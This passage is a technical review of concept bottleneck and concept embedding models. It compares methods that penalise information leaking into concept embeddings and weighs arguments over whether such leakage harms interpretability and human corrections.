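Researchers have come close on artificial images, where the concepts are easy to see. The methods below try to remove the information an embedding holds beyond its concept by adding a term to the training loss that grows with that information. They have removed less of it from embeddings of photographs, and removing it lowers label accuracy when the concept set is incomplete. MixCEM instead leaves the information in the embeddings and limits the harm it can do.

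### Minimal CBMs

Minimality requires I(ĉ; x | c) to be zero, so Almudévar and colleagues used this quantity as a penalty. Their Minimal CBM minimises the label loss plus β times the concept loss plus γ times the penalty. The penalty cannot be calculated exactly for a neural network, but they derived an upper bound on it.

1. For each input x, the encoder computes a mean f(x) and adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The embedding therefore follows a normal distribution, p(ĉ | x).
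2. Let p(ĉ | c) be the distribution of embeddings across all inputs with the concept value c. I(ĉ; x | c) is the average Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of p(ĉ | x) from p(ĉ | c). This divergence measures how much two distributions differ, and it is 0 only when they are identical.
3. Since p(ĉ | c) is unknown, the team replaces it with q(ĉ | c), a prediction of the embedding made from the concept value alone.
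4. With this replacement, the average divergence equals I(ĉ; x | c) plus the average divergence of p(ĉ | c) from q(ĉ | c). The second part cannot be negative, so the total is at least I(ĉ; x | c).
5. The team makes q a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 around a target g(c). The divergence is then ½‖f(x) − g(c)‖² nats, half the squared distance between the mean and the target.

The penalty therefore pulls all inputs with the same concept value towards one point. It uses the targets given earlier for binary (3 or −3), categorical and continuous concepts, so it works for all three types. The training algorithm fixes these targets, whereas the paper's list of settings describes g as a small network, but the upper limit holds in both cases.

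In the two-lamp example, suppose a model embeds "the left lamp is on" as two noisy numbers. The first has mean 3 when the left lamp is on and −3 when it is off. The second has mean a when the right lamp is on and −a when it is off. With targets of (3, 0) and (−3, 0), the penalty is a²/2 nats for every picture. At a = 3, the penalty is about 6.5 bits, but the true excess, which is the embedding's information about the right lamp, is only 0.99 bits. At a = 0.5, the penalty is 0.18 bits and the true excess is about 0.16 bits. The limit is therefore loose for large leaks but close for small ones. The penalty is zero only at a = 0, when the second number is pure noise.

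This also suggests that γ should be at least 1. Leaked information can lower the label loss by at most the number of excess nats in the embeddings, and the penalties add up to at least that number, so with such a γ leakage should never lower the total loss.

A person corrects a concept by replacing its representation with the target. For the two white-winged birds in the earlier example, the corrected CEM embeddings were (2, 0) and (1.5, 0.5). A Minimal CBM would send 3 to the label predictor for both birds.

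The penalty cannot produce two exact positions when the concept is hard to see. If a branch hides a bird's wings and the wings are white with probability p, the expected penalty is lowest when the mean is 3(2p − 1), the average of the two targets weighted by probability. This mean is 0 when p is 0.5 and 2.4 when p is 0.9. For unclear photographs, the penalty alone therefore favours a rescaled concept score, which can carry extra information like the score in a soft CBM.

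### What the penalty removed

To test for leakage, Almudévar and colleagues withheld known properties from the concept sets. In 3dshapes, for example, the label was the object's shape and the concepts were its colour and size. They kept only images in which these concepts, together with the floor and wall colours, determined the shape. They withheld the floor and wall colours and the viewing angle, which was unrelated to the label.

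Their measure, the uncertainty reduction ratio (URR), compares two classifiers, as Makonnen and colleagues did, but these predict a withheld property instead of the label. The URR is the drop in log loss from adding the model's bottleneck to the true concepts, divided by the property's entropy. The table shows the average URR, in percent, for withheld properties that help predict the label. MPI3D is another collection of artificial object images.

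| Model | MPI3D | 3dshapes | CIFAR-10 | CUB | AwA2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network without concepts | 35.0 | 45.5 | 19.8 | 3.8 | 1.5 |
| Ordinary CBM | 28.1 | 18.1 | 18.5 | 3.8 | 1.4 |
| CEM | 43.2 | 15.8 | 27.2 | 3.9 | 1.1 |
| Minimal CBM, low γ | 10.7 | 2.5 | 18.0 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| Minimal CBM, high γ | 0.0 | 0.0 | 17.6 | 2.4 | 0.7 |

The label accuracies, in percent, show how much this reduced accuracy. The last row gives the range for two hard CBMs that also model how concepts depend on one another.

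| Model | MPI3D | 3dshapes | CIFAR-10 | CUB | AwA2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CBM | 99.9 | 100.0 | 73.8 | 77.6 | 91.1 |
| CEM | 100.0 | 100.0 | 73.1 | 77.5 | 90.7 |
| Minimal CBM, low γ | 92.7 | 100.0 | 72.4 | 78.3 | 90.6 |
| Minimal CBM, high γ | 24.9 | 30.1 | 70.5 | 73.5 | 88.7 |
| Two hard CBMs | 24.2 | 29.7 | 62.3–68.9 | 73.5–75.5 | 89.9–91.8 |

On the two artificial datasets, the accuracy losses are consistent with which concepts are missing. An object's shape is hard to predict from its colour and size, so a model limited to these concepts should do poorly. With a high γ, the Minimal CBM is about as accurate as the hard CBMs, and its URR is zero.

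The low-γ result on 3dshapes shows that a small URR can be misleading. The bottleneck reveals almost nothing about either background colour, yet the model identifies every shape. If the concepts allow at most 30% accuracy, the bottleneck must hold at least 1.7 bits about the label beyond what the concepts provide. The model can extract the shape from the image and store it directly, without storing the background colours. The URR measures only the withheld properties, so it does not detect this shape information. The argument about γ implies that the low setting on this dataset, γ = 1, should have prevented the leak. Perhaps the code averages the penalty over concepts, which would weaken it.

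The results on photographs are less clear. On CIFAR-10, even the high setting leaves the URR close to that of an ordinary CBM. All the models mispredict about 15% of the concepts, so many images may be unclear enough for the penalty to favour graded scores. The modest loss of accuracy on this dataset is therefore no evidence that embeddings can be made minimal without losing more.

On CUB and AwA2, the URR is low for every model, and the differences between CEMs and Minimal CBMs are within the reported uncertainty. The remaining concepts already reveal most of the withheld attributes, leaving little for the URR to detect. On CUB, the team kept 12 of the 27 concept groups, or about 50 concepts. Since the true values of only 22 concepts can identify 83.6% of birds, missing concepts probably don't explain the fall to 73.5%. More likely, leaked information had been making up for mistakes in the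 concept predictions.

Two other results favour the penalty more clearly. For the viewing angle in 3dshapes, which is useless for predicting the label, the URR was 40.9% in CEMs and 0.0% in Minimal CBMs at every setting of γ. Concept accuracy on CUB fell only slightly, from 96.3% to 95.8%, at the high setting of γ.

The URR assumes that all the true concepts are known, so it cannot detect when an embedding of "white wings" also stores "white tail". The team therefore also calculated the oracle impurity score (OIS), which tests for other annotated concepts, and found that it improved as γ increased.

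In ordinary CBMs, correcting many concepts sometimes made label predictions worse. Minimal CBMs with low or medium γ generally responded best to corrections, especially when some concepts remained uncorrected. A higher γ helped more as the number of corrections grew. On AwA2, all methods responded almost identically. The paper's discussion of these interventions doesn't cover CEMs, so it is unclear whether Minimal CBMs respond better than CEMs do.

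### The same kind of penalty for vectors

A Minimal CBM represents a binary concept with one number, so it differs from a CEM in both the penalty and the size of the representation. *V-CEM* applies a similar penalty to embeddings of 16 numbers.

For each concept, the model learns two centres, μ⁺ for "present" and μ⁻ for "absent". The encoder computes a mean μ̂ and a variance σ² for each number in the embedding, using both the input and the concept value. It then draws the embedding from that normal distribution. The penalty is the KL divergence from a normal distribution with variance 1 around the matching centre:

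½(‖μ̂ − μ‖² + Σ(σ² − 1 − ln σ²)).

The first part pulls embeddings with the same concept value together, and the second pulls each variance towards 1. Without the penalty, the model behaves like a CEM, and with a very large penalty, it behaves like a CBM.

Suppose the active centre for "white wings" is (1.75, 0.25), and the embeddings of the two birds have means (2, 0) and (1.5, 0.5). If the variances are 1, the penalty is about 0.06 nats for each bird. An intervention replaces the whole embedding with the centre, so with the earlier label weights of 1 and −1, the concept contributes 1.5 for both birds. In the original CEM, the corrected vectors contributed 2 and 1.

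The authors weighted the penalty by 0.05 and the label loss by 0.1. A nat of leaked label information can therefore reduce the weighted label loss by up to 0.1 and, if the leak is small, add little more than 0.05 to the weighted penalty, so leakage can still lower the total loss.

On CelebA, V-CEM appears to have kept information from the photographs that the concepts lack. The label combined three attributes (wavy hair, black hair and male), and the seven concepts were other attributes, such as smiling. V-CEM and the original CEM both reached 64.5% accuracy, compared with 51.0% for a CBM with a two-layer label predictor. Correcting that CBM's concepts slightly lowered its accuracy, so mistakes in predicting concepts don't explain the gap.

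When the concepts determined the label, the penalty did not reduce accuracy. On a task of adding two handwritten digits, where the digits were the concepts, V-CEM scored 73.1%, the CEM 69.8% and the CBM 68.6%.

The paper measures leakage with Concept Representation Cohesiveness (CRC), a silhouette score that rises when embeddings form two tight, well-separated groups. When the task was to tell odd digits from even ones, CRC was 0.65 for the CEM and 0.98 for V-CEM. On CelebA, it was 0.32 for the CEM, 0.41 for V-CEM and 0.72 for the CBM.

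Harmless noise can lower CRC by spreading the vectors out, so a low CRC does not prove that an embedding leaks. If V-CEM's embeddings followed the target distributions exactly, with centres 2 apart in every dimension, they would be minimal, but their CRC would be only about 0.46. The accuracy on CelebA is better evidence of leakage.

When noise was added to the inputs, V-CEM responded better than the CEM to interventions. Intervening on V-CEM removed the damaged vector, whereas correcting a CEM would have left it in place. However, the authors intervened only on mispredicted concepts. If a person also confirmed the correct ones, V-CEM would replace those embeddings too and lose the useful information they held. If all seven CelebA concepts were confirmed or corrected, the label predictor would receive only fixed centres, so its accuracy could not exceed what the concepts allow.

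### Penalising all information about the input

Galliamov and colleagues penalise I(x; ĉ), the total information a representation carries about the input. Because the model computes ĉ from x, this total has two parts:

I(x; ĉ) = I(ĉ; c) + I(ĉ; x | c).

The first part is information about the concept, which the embedding should hold, and the second is the excess. Minimal CBMs penalise only the excess. In the lamp example, an embedding of the left lamp that stored only c₁ and one that stored only c₂ would both carry 1 bit about the picture, so the penalty on the total would be the same for both, and only the concept loss would favour the correct one.

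The objective also rewards information about the label by 1 per bit, while the penalty is β per bit. The team used β = 0.5. As written, the objective discourages storing irrelevant details such as the colour of the sky, but it can still reward leaked information that helps predict the label.

The team turned this objective into two training losses. Both add noise to the concept representation, with a standard deviation that the model learns.

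- IB_B replaces the mutual information with limits that are easier to calculate. The result is the label loss plus (1 − β) times the concept loss, minus (1 − β) times the entropy of the representation. No term measures information about the input directly. The estimate of entropy is the sum of the logarithms of the noise levels, so this loss rewards noisier representations.
- IB_E estimates I(x; ĉ) directly. It compares how likely a representation is for its own image with how likely it is on average for a random sample of training images.

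The team added each loss to IntCEM, but not to the original CEM. On CUB, IntCEM's OIS fell from 8.74% to 6.15% with IB_B and 6.07% with IB_E. Label accuracy rose from 75.9% to 77.8% and 77.3%, respectively, and concept accuracy rose slightly.

These gains are hard to attribute to compression. When the team varied the penalty's weight, β, from 0.10 to 0.90 in a soft CBM, accuracy on CUB stayed between 72.2% and 72.9%, compared with 70.8% for the original model. If the penalty caused the improvement, a ninefold change in its weight should have affected accuracy more. None of these tests used β = 0, so they don't separate the effect of the penalty from that of the added noise. In the information-plane analysis, I(x; ĉ) fell for IntCEM as intended, but rose for the soft CBM. Galliamov and colleagues argue that the original soft CBM had compressed too much and lost useful information.

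The leakage results on the other two datasets, AwA2 and aPY (everyday objects and animals), are doubtful. The average scores for the two datasets never differ by more than 0.13 percentage points, although they contain different images and concepts. Two of the unmodified models also have identical scores and margins of error on AwA2 and CUB.

The new losses don't change how interventions work, so correcting a concept in IntCEM still selects a vector computed from the photograph. With these losses, accuracy rose steadily as the team corrected more concepts, while the original soft CBM's accuracy dipped partway through. For soft CBMs on CUB, IB_B raised average accuracy over the whole sequence of corrections from 54.4% to 65.6%.

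The reported rise in accuracy is compatible with the losses in Minimal CBMs. The full CUB concept set determines the species, so removing excess information need not reduce accuracy. The team also halved the concept sets, which would have been a better test of whether removing this information reduces accuracy, but reported only impurity scores for those models.

*Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Moreau, Pineau Ferrand et al., 2026) uses a narrower penalty. It represents each concept with one number and penalises the squared difference between the label information in the learned concept and that in its annotation. This penalty is the concepts-task leakage score (CTL) without clipping, so it also penalises a concept that holds too little label information. The penalty does not directly discourage a model from storing information that is irrelevant to the label, such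 as the colour of the sky in an image where the sky doesn't matter.

Because these papers measure leakage differently, their figures do not show which method works best.

| Method | What it penalises | Representation after a correction | Main leakage measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal CBM | I(ĉ; x \| c) | Target for the concept value | URR, for withheld properties |
| V-CEM | Distance from a learned distribution for each concept value | Learned centre | CRC, for the spread of the vectors |
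| IntCEM with IB_B or IB_E | I(x; ĉ), through an approximation | Vector computed from the input | OIS and the niche impurity score (NIS), for other annotated concepts |

A URR of 2.4% on CUB, for instance, is a share of entropy, while an OIS of 6.07% comes from differences between AUCs.

### One fixed vector for each concept value

The limit of this compression is the strictly faithful CEM, in which c⁺ and c⁻ do not vary with the input and the model rounds the concept score to 0 or 1. Its embedding carries no more information than the output of a hard CBM.

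Without rounding, the mixed vector is p·c⁺ + (1 − p)·c⁻, which lies on the line between the two fixed vectors. Its position depends only on the score p, so the embedding carries no more information than a soft CBM's score. The extra dimensions don't help a linear label predictor either. For example, if c⁺ = (2, 0), c⁻ = (0, 1) and the label weights are 1 and −1, the concept contributes 2p − (1 − p), or 3p − 1. A soft CBM could compute the same contribution from p with a weight of 3 and a bias of −1.

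Most of the original reason for using vectors therefore disappears. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues introduced vectors to add capacity when concept annotations are incomplete, but a minimal embedding cannot use that capacity to store what the annotations lack. Fixed vectors don't solve the XOR task either, because the 75% limit for a linear predictor still applies. A label predictor with a hidden layer could solve the task using one number per concept.

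Vectors can still be useful for concepts with more than two values. If a single number represented wing colour, a linear predictor would have to treat the colours as points on a scale, with one colour between two others. A vector can avoid this by giving each colour a separate position, although a group of yes/no concepts would also avoid it.

The embedding of a continuous concept can trace a curve as the concept's value changes. Suppose a species has wings between 12 and 16 cm long, while other species have shorter or longer ones. A linear predictor given only the length ℓ can make the species steadily more or less likely as length increases, but it cannot favour the middle of the range. If the embedding is (ℓ, ℓ²), the predictor can compute −(ℓ − 14)² + 4, which is positive only between 12 and 16 cm. Two birds with equally long wings still have the same embedding, so the second number adds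 no information about anything else in the photograph.

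## Is the extra information a fault?

Removing extra information from embeddings lowers accuracy when the concept set is incomplete, so it is worth doing only if the information causes harm. Parisini and colleagues argue that it does. Espinosa Zarlenga, who was lead author on the paper that introduced concept embedding models (CEMs), argues that some of it is harmless and even necessary.

### The case against leakage

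Parisini and colleagues call a concept bottleneck model (CBM) interpretable when a person can trace each output back to the predicted levels of the named concepts. A CEM does not meet this standard, because its label predictor receives vectors that the concept scores do not determine.

Their biopsy example shows why this could matter. In it, a model that recommends cancer treatment has no concept for signs of spread, but stores them in its representation of tumour grade. Suppose two patients have identical concept scores, but the model has detected signs of spread in only one of them. It recommends chemotherapy for that patient and surgery for the other. A clinician who reads the scores cannot find or check the reason for the difference.

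Parisini and colleagues conclude that CEMs may be ill-suited to high-risk applications. They advise developers to first train several label predictors, from simple to complex, on the true concept values. If none is accurate enough and no further annotations are available, they say developers should accept that the task does not suit a concept-based model. But they say some leakage may be acceptable in soft CBMs with strong concept supervision, because the model may still rely mainly on its concepts.

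### The case for some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga replies that concept sets are usually incomplete, so this advice would rule out concept-based models for most real tasks. Generating concepts automatically with large pretrained models does not solve the problem, because models built on those concepts still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks. In the biopsy example, a model that used only the concepts would have to give both patients the same advice, which would be wrong for one of them.

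He also objects that critics of leakage rarely define interpretability in a way that evidence could refute. The objection seems unfair to Parisini and colleagues, because researchers can test their standard by looking for inputs with the same concept scores but different predicted labels.

He also goes too far in claiming that when concepts are incomplete, even models without leakage cannot fully explain their predictions. A hard CBM's prediction follows entirely from its rounded concept values, so those values explain the prediction even when it is wrong, though they cannot explain the correct label. His argument would be stronger if it said that no model can be both as accurate as the input allows and fully explained by an incomplete concept set.

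### What makes leakage benign

Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign when each concept's representation Ĉᵢ can be split into two parts. One part, C̄ᵢ, is what an intervention changes. The other, the residual Rᵢ, holds everything else. Writing R for all the residuals together and C₋ᵢ for all the concepts except concept i, the split must meet two conditions:

- Sufficiency: I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C). The residuals hold all the information about the label that the input contains and the concepts lack.
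- Localisation: I(Y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ). When we know everything else in the bottleneck, C̄ᵢ tells us as much about the label as the true concept would if we knew all the other true concepts.

"Sufficiency" here means having enough information to predict the label, rather than the concept as in earlier sections. When the concept set is incomplete, a model can achieve this only by storing information beyond the concepts, so a bottleneck made of minimal embeddings would be insufficient.

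The two lamps can illustrate both conditions. Suppose only the left lamp, c₁, has an annotation, and the label records the state of both lamps. The input then contains 1 bit of information about the label that c₁ does not.

| Part an intervention changes | Residual | Sufficiency | Localisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| c₁ | c₂ | Met | Met |
| c₁ | Nothing | Not met | Met |
| c₁ | c₁ and c₂ | Met | Not met |

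In the last row, the residual alone determines the label, so the label predictor could work without using the part that a person can correct. Localisation is meant to exclude such cases.

But localisation does not exclude them when concepts overlap. Suppose there are four yes/no concepts, one for each possible wing colour. Any three determine the fourth, so no single concept adds information to the others, and the right-hand side of the localisation condition is 0. If the residual contained a complete code for the species, the left-hand side would also be 0. The model would then meet both conditions even if its label predictor ignored every concept. Applying the condition to the whole wing-colour group would help, unless other concepts already revealed the colour.

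### Training for benign leakage

To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training loss. The term, L_int, is the label loss after every concept has been set to its true value. If the corrected bottleneck consists of the true concepts and the residuals, the lowest value this loss can reach is

H(Y | C, R) = H(Y | C) − I(Y; R | C).

H(Y | C) depends only on the data, so training cannot change it. Minimising the loss therefore maximises I(Y; R | C), the quantity in the sufficiency condition.

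This proof assumes that a correction puts the true concept value in the bottleneck, which a CEM does not guarantee. In the earlier curtain example, L_int would be at its minimum even though the corrected embedding held no information about the left lamp.

Espinosa Zarlenga has no similar proof for localisation, but suggests that it arises from simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn simple solutions before complicated ones. During training with L_int, the true value of each concept always appears in the same place. The simplest solution is for the label predictor to read the concept there and for the rest of the bottleneck to store only what is missing, since storing the concept again elsewhere would take extra work.

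He tested this idea on an ordinary network with no concept loss, using the CUB task with 22 concepts. During training, he assigned each concept to one neuron and overwrote these neurons with the true concept values to calculate L_int. The network learned to respond to corrections. Without corrections, the neurons predicted their assigned concepts with an average AUC of 0.81, although he had not directly trained them to do so.

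This supports part of the hypothesis. An AUC of 0.81 is well above chance, but models trained on the concept labels reach about 0.94. The AUC measures only what each neuron contains. Localisation also requires that the other neurons do not make the concept's neuron redundant, and he did not measure this redundancy.

### The evidence from 22 bird concepts

The main evidence comes from the same 22-concept task. The hybrid CBM with 500 unannotated units scored 73.3%, and the independently trained soft CBM scored 47.6%. Espinosa Zarlenga trained the hybrid with L_int and treats the independent CBM as having minimal leakage. The two models predicted the concepts about equally well, with average AUCs of 0.937 and 0.939.

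He then checked whether the two models used the concepts in similar ways. Both have linear label predictors, which give each number in the bottleneck a weight for each species. For every species, he took the five largest weights in each model and counted how many belonged to the same concepts.

| Models compared | Average overlap, out of 5 |
|---|---|
| Two independent CBMs with different random starts | 4.45 |
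| Hybrid CBM with L_int and independent CBM | 4.31 |
| Hybrid CBM without L_int and independent CBM | 2.01 |

The overlap of 4.31 is striking because five numbers chosen at random from the hybrid's 522 would share, on average, only about 0.05 with the independent CBM's top five. He found the same pattern when he compared more or fewer weights. He asks why the hybrid shouldn't count as interpretable if the independent CBM does.

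The largest weights do not show how much of a prediction depends on the concepts. Suppose five concepts add 4 each to a species' score, for a total of 20. If the 500 other units add only 0.1 each, they contribute 50, although none of them has a weight in the top five. The hybrid was also right about 26 percentage points more often than the independent CBM with equally good concept predictions, so many of its correct answers must depend on something the independent CBM lacks.

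Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, distinguish functional interpretability from representation interpretability. A model has functional interpretability when people can understand the calculation that produces the label, as with a short list of weights. It has representation interpretability when that calculation uses only quantities people can understand. Comparing weights tests the calculation, but Parisini and colleagues object mainly to the quantities it uses.

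The accuracy gap is also weaker evidence that leakage is necessary than it seems. The true values of what appear to be the same 22 concepts are enough for 83.6% accuracy, so missing concepts cannot be the only reason the independent CBM did so much worse than the hybrid. A linear label predictor can choose the species whose concept values match best, so linearity does not explain the gap either. Errors in the predicted concepts probably explain much of it. The hybrid's extra units may therefore have been compensating for these errors as well as for missing concepts, and better concept predictions might have achieved some of the same gain without leakage.

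The argument from incompleteness is stronger on tasks such as Dot, where the CEM's accuracy was far above the limit set by the true concepts.

### Do these results apply to CEMs?

The weight comparison reveals little about CEMs, because a hybrid CBM keeps its concepts and residuals separate by design and a CEM does not. In a hybrid CBM, each concept has one number, and a correction changes only that number.

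In the earlier example, correcting the score from 0.1 to 1 changed the first white-winged bird's embedding by (1.8, −0.9) and the second's by (1.8, −0.45). The correction changed both numbers in the vector, and the change in the second number depended on the photograph. Some other way of dividing the vector might still satisfy Espinosa Zarlenga's definition, but he does not identify one for a trained CEM.

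His appendices do include CEMs. Those trained without RandInt hardly improved when he corrected their concepts, but adding L_int made the corrections effective, both on the 22-concept task and on other datasets. The extra loss increased training time by only about 10%. However, he reports the effects of correction only as curves of label accuracy, which cannot show what the corrected vectors contain. The appendices do not compare CEM weights or test localisation in CEM vectors.

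A more direct test would measure how much each concept affects the label in different photographs. In a CEM with a linear label predictor, switching a concept from absent to present changes a species' score by w·(c⁺ − c⁻), where w is the species' weights for that embedding. With the earlier weights of 1 and −1, this change is 3 for the first bird and 2.5 for the second. If the concept's effect were fully separate from the residual, the change would be the same for every photograph. If it varied widely, a person could not know how much the concept mattered without knowing what else the vectors contained.

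The appendices also show that L_int does not make all leakage harmless. On a version of the animal dataset AwA2 with only nine concepts, a jointly trained soft CBM with L_int was more accurate than an independent CBM before any corrections. The first corrections lowered the joint model's accuracy, because correcting a soft CBM's concept score erases any information that has leaked into it.

### When a correct answer makes the prediction worse

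*Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) proves with a counterexample that the two conditions do not guarantee that corrections help. Espinosa Zarlenga and one of Parisini's co-authors also worked on the paper.

In a version of their example, C is an annotated concept, U is a property without an annotation, and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The label is C + 10U. The model gets C wrong 1% of the time, and its residual records whether U differs from the *predicted* C. The label predictor recovers U by comparing the residual with the value of C that it receives.

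If the model gets C wrong, the comparison still gives the right U, so the predicted label is off by only 1. When a person corrects C, the residual stays the same, so the comparison gives the wrong U and the label is off by 10. The mean squared error rises from 0.01 to 1, although localisation holds exactly and the residual falls short of sufficiency by only 0.08 bits.

The correction makes the errors larger but no more frequent, since the label was already wrong in the same 1% of cases. Training with L_int would also discourage this solution, because storing U directly would remove all error after correction. So the example shows that the two conditions are not enough, but not that the training method fails.

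Verghese and colleagues tested the method separately by training hybrid CBMs on 80 different sets of 50 CUB concepts. Correcting all 50 concepts increased the average label loss by 0.0198 without L_int and reduced it by 0.0019 with L_int. But people will rarely correct all 50, so the team also tracked the loss as concepts were corrected in 512 random orders. Even with L_int, the loss rose above its starting value at some point in 91.2% of these sequences.

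Most of this harm was small. The largest increase found for each model averaged 0.0054, which corresponds to lowering the typical probability of the correct species by about 0.5%. The team counted any increase above 0.00000001 as harmful, so the 91.2% includes trivial cases. However, each figure is an average over all test photographs. The harm to a single photograph could be much larger, which matters because a clinician who corrects a concept needs to know the effect on one patient.

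Adding a penalty for any correction that increases the loss reduced the share of harmful sequences to 51.4% and the average largest increase to 0.0004. Label accuracy stayed at about 78%. Harm also tended to be greater when the concept set left more of the label unexplained, which is when Espinosa Zarlenga considers leakage most necessary. The experiments did not include CEMs.

### What is a partial explanation worth?

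Espinosa Zarlenga argues that a partial explanation is still useful, since experts also give partial explanations of their decisions. He sees little reason to prefer a less accurate model whose concepts are just as incomplete.

But the value of a partial explanation depends on whether people can tell what it leaves out. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kalampalikis, Gupta et al., 2025) gives an example from clothing images, where the concept "tops" covers T-shirts, pullovers and shirts. An explanation could state that the model recognised a top and then used unnamed information to choose among the three. It would be incomplete, but the reader would know which step was unexplained. A CEM shows only its concept scores, so a prediction that follows from the concepts looks the same as one in which other information has outweighed them.

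Kalampalikis and colleagues put the unnamed information in a separate side-channel and limit how much the model relies on it. They do not count accuracy gained through this channel as leakage, because the design explicitly allows for it. They also propose a measure of how much predictions depend on the concepts and how much on the side-channel.

Debot and Marra developed a measure of this kind and treat CEMs as one of the models it covers. Their Sidechannel Independence Score is the share of inputs for which the predicted label stays the same when the side-channel no longer depends on the input. For a CEM, one could calculate it as follows:

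1. Predict the label for a photograph in the usual way.
2. Keep the photograph's concept scores, but replace its active and inactive vectors with those of each training photograph in turn.
3. Average the resulting label probabilities and take the most likely label.
4. Check whether the two predictions agree, and repeat for every test photograph.

A score of 60% would mean that the side-channel changes the prediction for 40% of photographs. With 1,000 test inputs, the paper gives a 95% confidence interval of 58% to 62% for that score, but the formula it cites gives about 56% to 64%. Debot and Marra found that leading side-channel models relied heavily on their side-channels when trained only for accuracy. Penalising the difference between the two predictions reduced this reliance and improved the models' response to interventions.

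The score can be low even when the concept set is complete, because a linear label predictor may need the side-channel to compute XOR. A high score can also be misleading if researchers measure it only before corrections. In the curtain example, the uncorrected embedding is always 0.5, so replacing the vectors changes nothing and the score is 100%. After someone enters the true state of the left lamp, the original vectors give the right label every time, while the replacements give only a guess, so the score falls to 50%.

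Showing both predictions for each case would answer part of the objection. In the biopsy example, the clinician would see that the concepts alone point to surgery but the full model recommends chemotherapy. This would indicate that something outside the concepts had changed the advice, and the clinician could order a scan to look for spread. But the clinician still would not know what the model had detected. It might be a real sign of spread or a difference in how two hospitals stain their samples.

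Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that such shortcuts are a legitimate safety concern but sets them aside because they affect neural networks in general. That is a fair reason not to blame CEMs alone, but it does not make CEMs suitable for high-risk use. A CEM that makes this kind of mistake also displays a list of medical concepts that appears to justify its advice, which an ordinary network does not. However, a clinician can give a CEM information that an ordinary network could not use. Deciding which difference matters more would require testing whether clinicians catch more errors with one model than with the other. The user studies that Espinosa Zarlenga cites are about how much people value or trust accuracy and explanations, and neither side's experiments tested people supervising these models.
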